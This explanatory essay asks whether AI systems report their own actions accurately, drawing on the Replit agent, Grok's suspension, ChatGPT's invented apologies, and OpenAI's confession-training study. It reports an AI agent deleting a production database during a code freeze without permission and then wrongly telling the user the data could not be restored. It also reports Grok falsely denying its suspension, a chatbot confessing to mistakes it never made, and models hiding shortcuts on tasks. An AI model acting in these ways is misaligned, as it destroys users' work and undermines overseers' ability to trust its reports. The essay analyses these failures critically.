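Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Lemkin's question: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent agreed, listed what it had done and called it a "catastrophic failure on my part". It rated the damage 95 out of 100 when asked for a score.

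The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025), the agent said that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, did not support databases and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

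| What the agent told Lemkin | Was it in the question? | What proved true |
|---|---|---|
| It had deleted the live database | Yes | Replit's chief executive confirmed that it deleted live data |
| It had no permission and there was a freeze | Yes | Matches Lemkin's account of the instructions |
| The loss covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | No | News reports gave similar totals, but no separate count |
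| It "panicked instead of thinking" | No | Nothing to check it against |
| A rollback could not restore the data | No | False |

The agent was right about the points that Lemkin had supplied. Its advice about recovery, which would have been its most useful addition, was wrong. A user who trusted that advice might have given up on data that was still there.

A passage in Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, could have helped. It says that a rollback includes "any database changes", but also that a rollback affects the "development environment", so a careful reader might have wondered whether it covered a live database. "I don't know, try it" would have been a reasonable answer. Instead, the agent gave a definite no and added a detail about destroyed versions that made the answer sound researched.

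The same passage lists "AI conversation context" among the things a rollback reverts. If the rollback works as described, a user who restores the database may also remove the conversation in which the agent deleted it. Any answers about the deletion would then have to be based on whatever the user typed next, or on logs kept elsewhere.

The agent's explanation that it "panicked" is harder to assess. Fortune (2025) describes the panic as a response to database queries that returned no records. A log could confirm the empty results and the commands that followed, but not the panic. People often explain rash mistakes this way, so the word could have come from training text regardless of what happened inside the network.

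### How an accusation supplies the confession

Lemkin's question already mentioned the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, so the agent could have written the first part of its reply either by looking up its own commands or by simply agreeing with him. When a user has already described what a system did wrong, a correct confession is weak evidence that the system checked anything.

On the blog AI Weirdness, Janelle Shane described opening new ChatGPT conversations and complaining about things that had never happened, for which ChatGPT then apologised. When told it had recommended a giraffe as chief executive of a startup, ChatGPT replied that it had relied too heavily on "superficial traits" and had neglected the candidate's lack of business sense. It also apologised for releasing dinosaurs in Central Park and said it was already taking steps to remove them.

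ChatGPT may have recognised these as jokes and played along, but Shane got the same result with a believable complaint. When told that it had recommended planting radishes too late, ChatGPT apologised and said it had given generic advice better suited to tomatoes or beans. The explanation makes sense as gardening, but ChatGPT had given no such advice. Shane concludes that apologies and self-reflection from chatbots are meaningless. That goes too far for a system that can read a record of its actions, but the examples show that a chatbot can apologise without such a record.

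A chatbot that admits to every mistake it is accused of would look honest in ordinary use, because most people who complain about a mistake have seen one. If 90 of 100 accusations are true, the chatbot will be right 90% of the time, which is no better than always guessing the most common answer.

To find out whether an admission is grounded, a tester has to include false accusations as controls, like trials without an injection. It also helps to ask a question that doesn't contain its own answer, such as "Which commands have you run since noon, and what did each one return?" The user can then compare the reply with the log.

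Lemkin drew a similar lesson. He told Fortune that with more experience, "I would have challenged that and found out … it was wrong." "That" refers to the agent's statement that it had deleted the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, so Lemkin probably meant that the impression that the data was lost for good was wrong.

### Grok and its suspension

On August 11, 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs there. Users said the suspension lasted less than half an hour. When Grok returned, they asked it what had happened, and it gave these answers, among others:

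- xAI had removed some "inappropriate posts" and added safeguards against hate speech.
- X had suspended it for saying that Israel and the US were committing genocide in Gaza.
- There had been a technical bug, or users had flagged incorrect answers.
- There had been no suspension, and a screenshot of it was probably fake.
- The reason was unclear, because neither X nor xAI had made a statement.

The denial was false. The other answers are harder to judge because nobody gave an official reason, according to AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025). Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". The error could have been a bug, or a mistaken decision by a moderator or an automatic filter. Some of the explanations could be true together, since users might have flagged the posts about Gaza. But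 Grok presented each one as the reason, and it can't have had good grounds for all of them.

X decided internally to suspend Grok's account. Unless someone at the company passed on the reason, Grok had no more access to it than its users did. Its explanation could change with the wording of the question, the other posts in the thread and its search results.

It defended its denial in a reply that Futurism quotes: "If [my account] were suspended, I couldn't reply to you!" This reasoning is sound about the present, but the users were asking about a suspension that had already ended.

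Grok's most accurate answer appears in The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025). The answer first states that the reason was unclear, then adds that "Grok itself claimed" in deleted posts that its comments on Gaza were the cause. Grok described itself in the third person, apparently from public posts, as any user could have done. Its earlier guess had become a source for its later answer. Gizmodo (2025) may also have used Grok as a source. It opens by presenting "inappropriate posts" as the reason for the suspension, but the only statement it quotes with that phrase comes from Grok.

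Grok also told an AFP reporter that a July update had loosened its filters and that xAI was "constantly fiddling with my settings". xAI controls those settings, and parts of the story match earlier public controversies about Grok. A reporter would need to see the changes, or hear from someone who had made them, to know whether they were related to the suspension.

The three systems lacked different things:

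| | o3 | Replit's agent | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation | Yes, including its false claim | Yes | The thread it was answering |
| Earlier reasoning | Probably removed | Unclear | Probably irrelevant, since X made the decision |
| Tools | No code tool, as its setup showed | Could run database commands | Could apparently find public posts |
| Record that would settle the question | The list of tools | Command log and a test of the rollback | X's internal records |
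| Was that record within reach? | Yes | Mostly | No |

Better records would therefore have helped Grok most. o3's main problem was that it didn't use the information it had. ChatGPT's voice mode, which named the wrong underlying model to a user in 2026, was closer to Grok's position because it couldn't look up the service's setup inside its own network.

### Giving the system a record to read

Soon after the incident, Masad announced changes to Replit's product: automatic separation of live and development databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. These measures limit the damage whether or not the agent's account of itself is true. On August 1, 2025, Replit's head of developer relations announced that the agent now had direct access to the company's documentation (Palmer, 2025). This addressed part of the problem of false advice about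 rollbacks, but the agent would still have had to look up the right passage and interpret it correctly.

By May 2026, the agent could also investigate failures. According to Replit (2026), when a published app goes down, the user can have the agent collect the affected periods, read the logs and code, and propose a fix. A company note from November 2026, reproduced in Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes*, adds that the agent can check current incidents, known issues and the platform's limits. The notices don't state how often it reaches the right conclusion. But its access to logs makes its answers easier to check, because a user can ask for the log line behind a claim.

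A log of events may still not show what caused a failure. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning was one of three changes that Anthropic blamed for complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026, and Claude could have known more about some of these changes than others.

| Change | Period | Could Claude have seen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Probably not, since the software sends this as a setting |
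| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Only indirectly, from gaps in what it could see |
| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | Yes, it was in the system prompt |

Claude could have quoted the instruction that capped most final replies at 100 words, but the prompt contained no indication that the cap would make its programming worse. Anthropic discovered the effect by removing lines from the prompt and repeating its tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the missing reasoning, partly because an unrelated change hid the bug in most of its own sessions. Any explanation Claude gave a user during those weeks would have been a guess, even if it happened to mention memory.

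Models were more useful when Anthropic gave them the code. In a later test, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug in the change that had introduced it when given all the relevant code. Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic already knew about this single bug and gives no count of false alarms, so the result doesn't establish how well Opus 4.7 would find unknown faults. But it illustrates a way to diagnose a system's failures without relying on its memory of them, since a different model or a person could read the same code.

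### Training a model to admit what it did

Records don't help if a model misreports them. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described a possible remedy in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After answering a request, a version of GPT-5 had to write a separate report, called a confession, that listed the instructions it was supposed to follow and whether it had followed them. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, so a model that had cheated on a task could admit it without losing the task's reward.

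Rewarding the confession separately matters because a single reward for the whole reply can favour hiding a shortcut. If the grader is fooled, a false "I ran the tests" gets the same reward as a true one, while a model that admits it didn't run them may lose its reward. With separate rewards, admitting the shortcut is the better choice, as long as the confession's grader can tell whether the confession is true.

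When OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Whether that is a good result depends on how often the model broke instructions. If it did so in 5% of cases, the figure would be 5% even if it never confessed, so 4.4% would be poor. If it did so in 40% of cases, 4.4% would mean that it confessed about nine times in ten. A model could also score 0% by confessing to everything, as ChatGPT did with the giraffe, so the rate of false confessions matters too.

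The confession comes immediately after the answer and follows a fixed set of questions, whereas Lemkin's agent was responding some time after the event to an angry user who had already accused it. Training on confessions might help there too, but a model that no longer has the reasoning behind an action can only confess to what is in the remaining record. It may also omit violations that it fails to identify, and rewarding honesty won't correct that.
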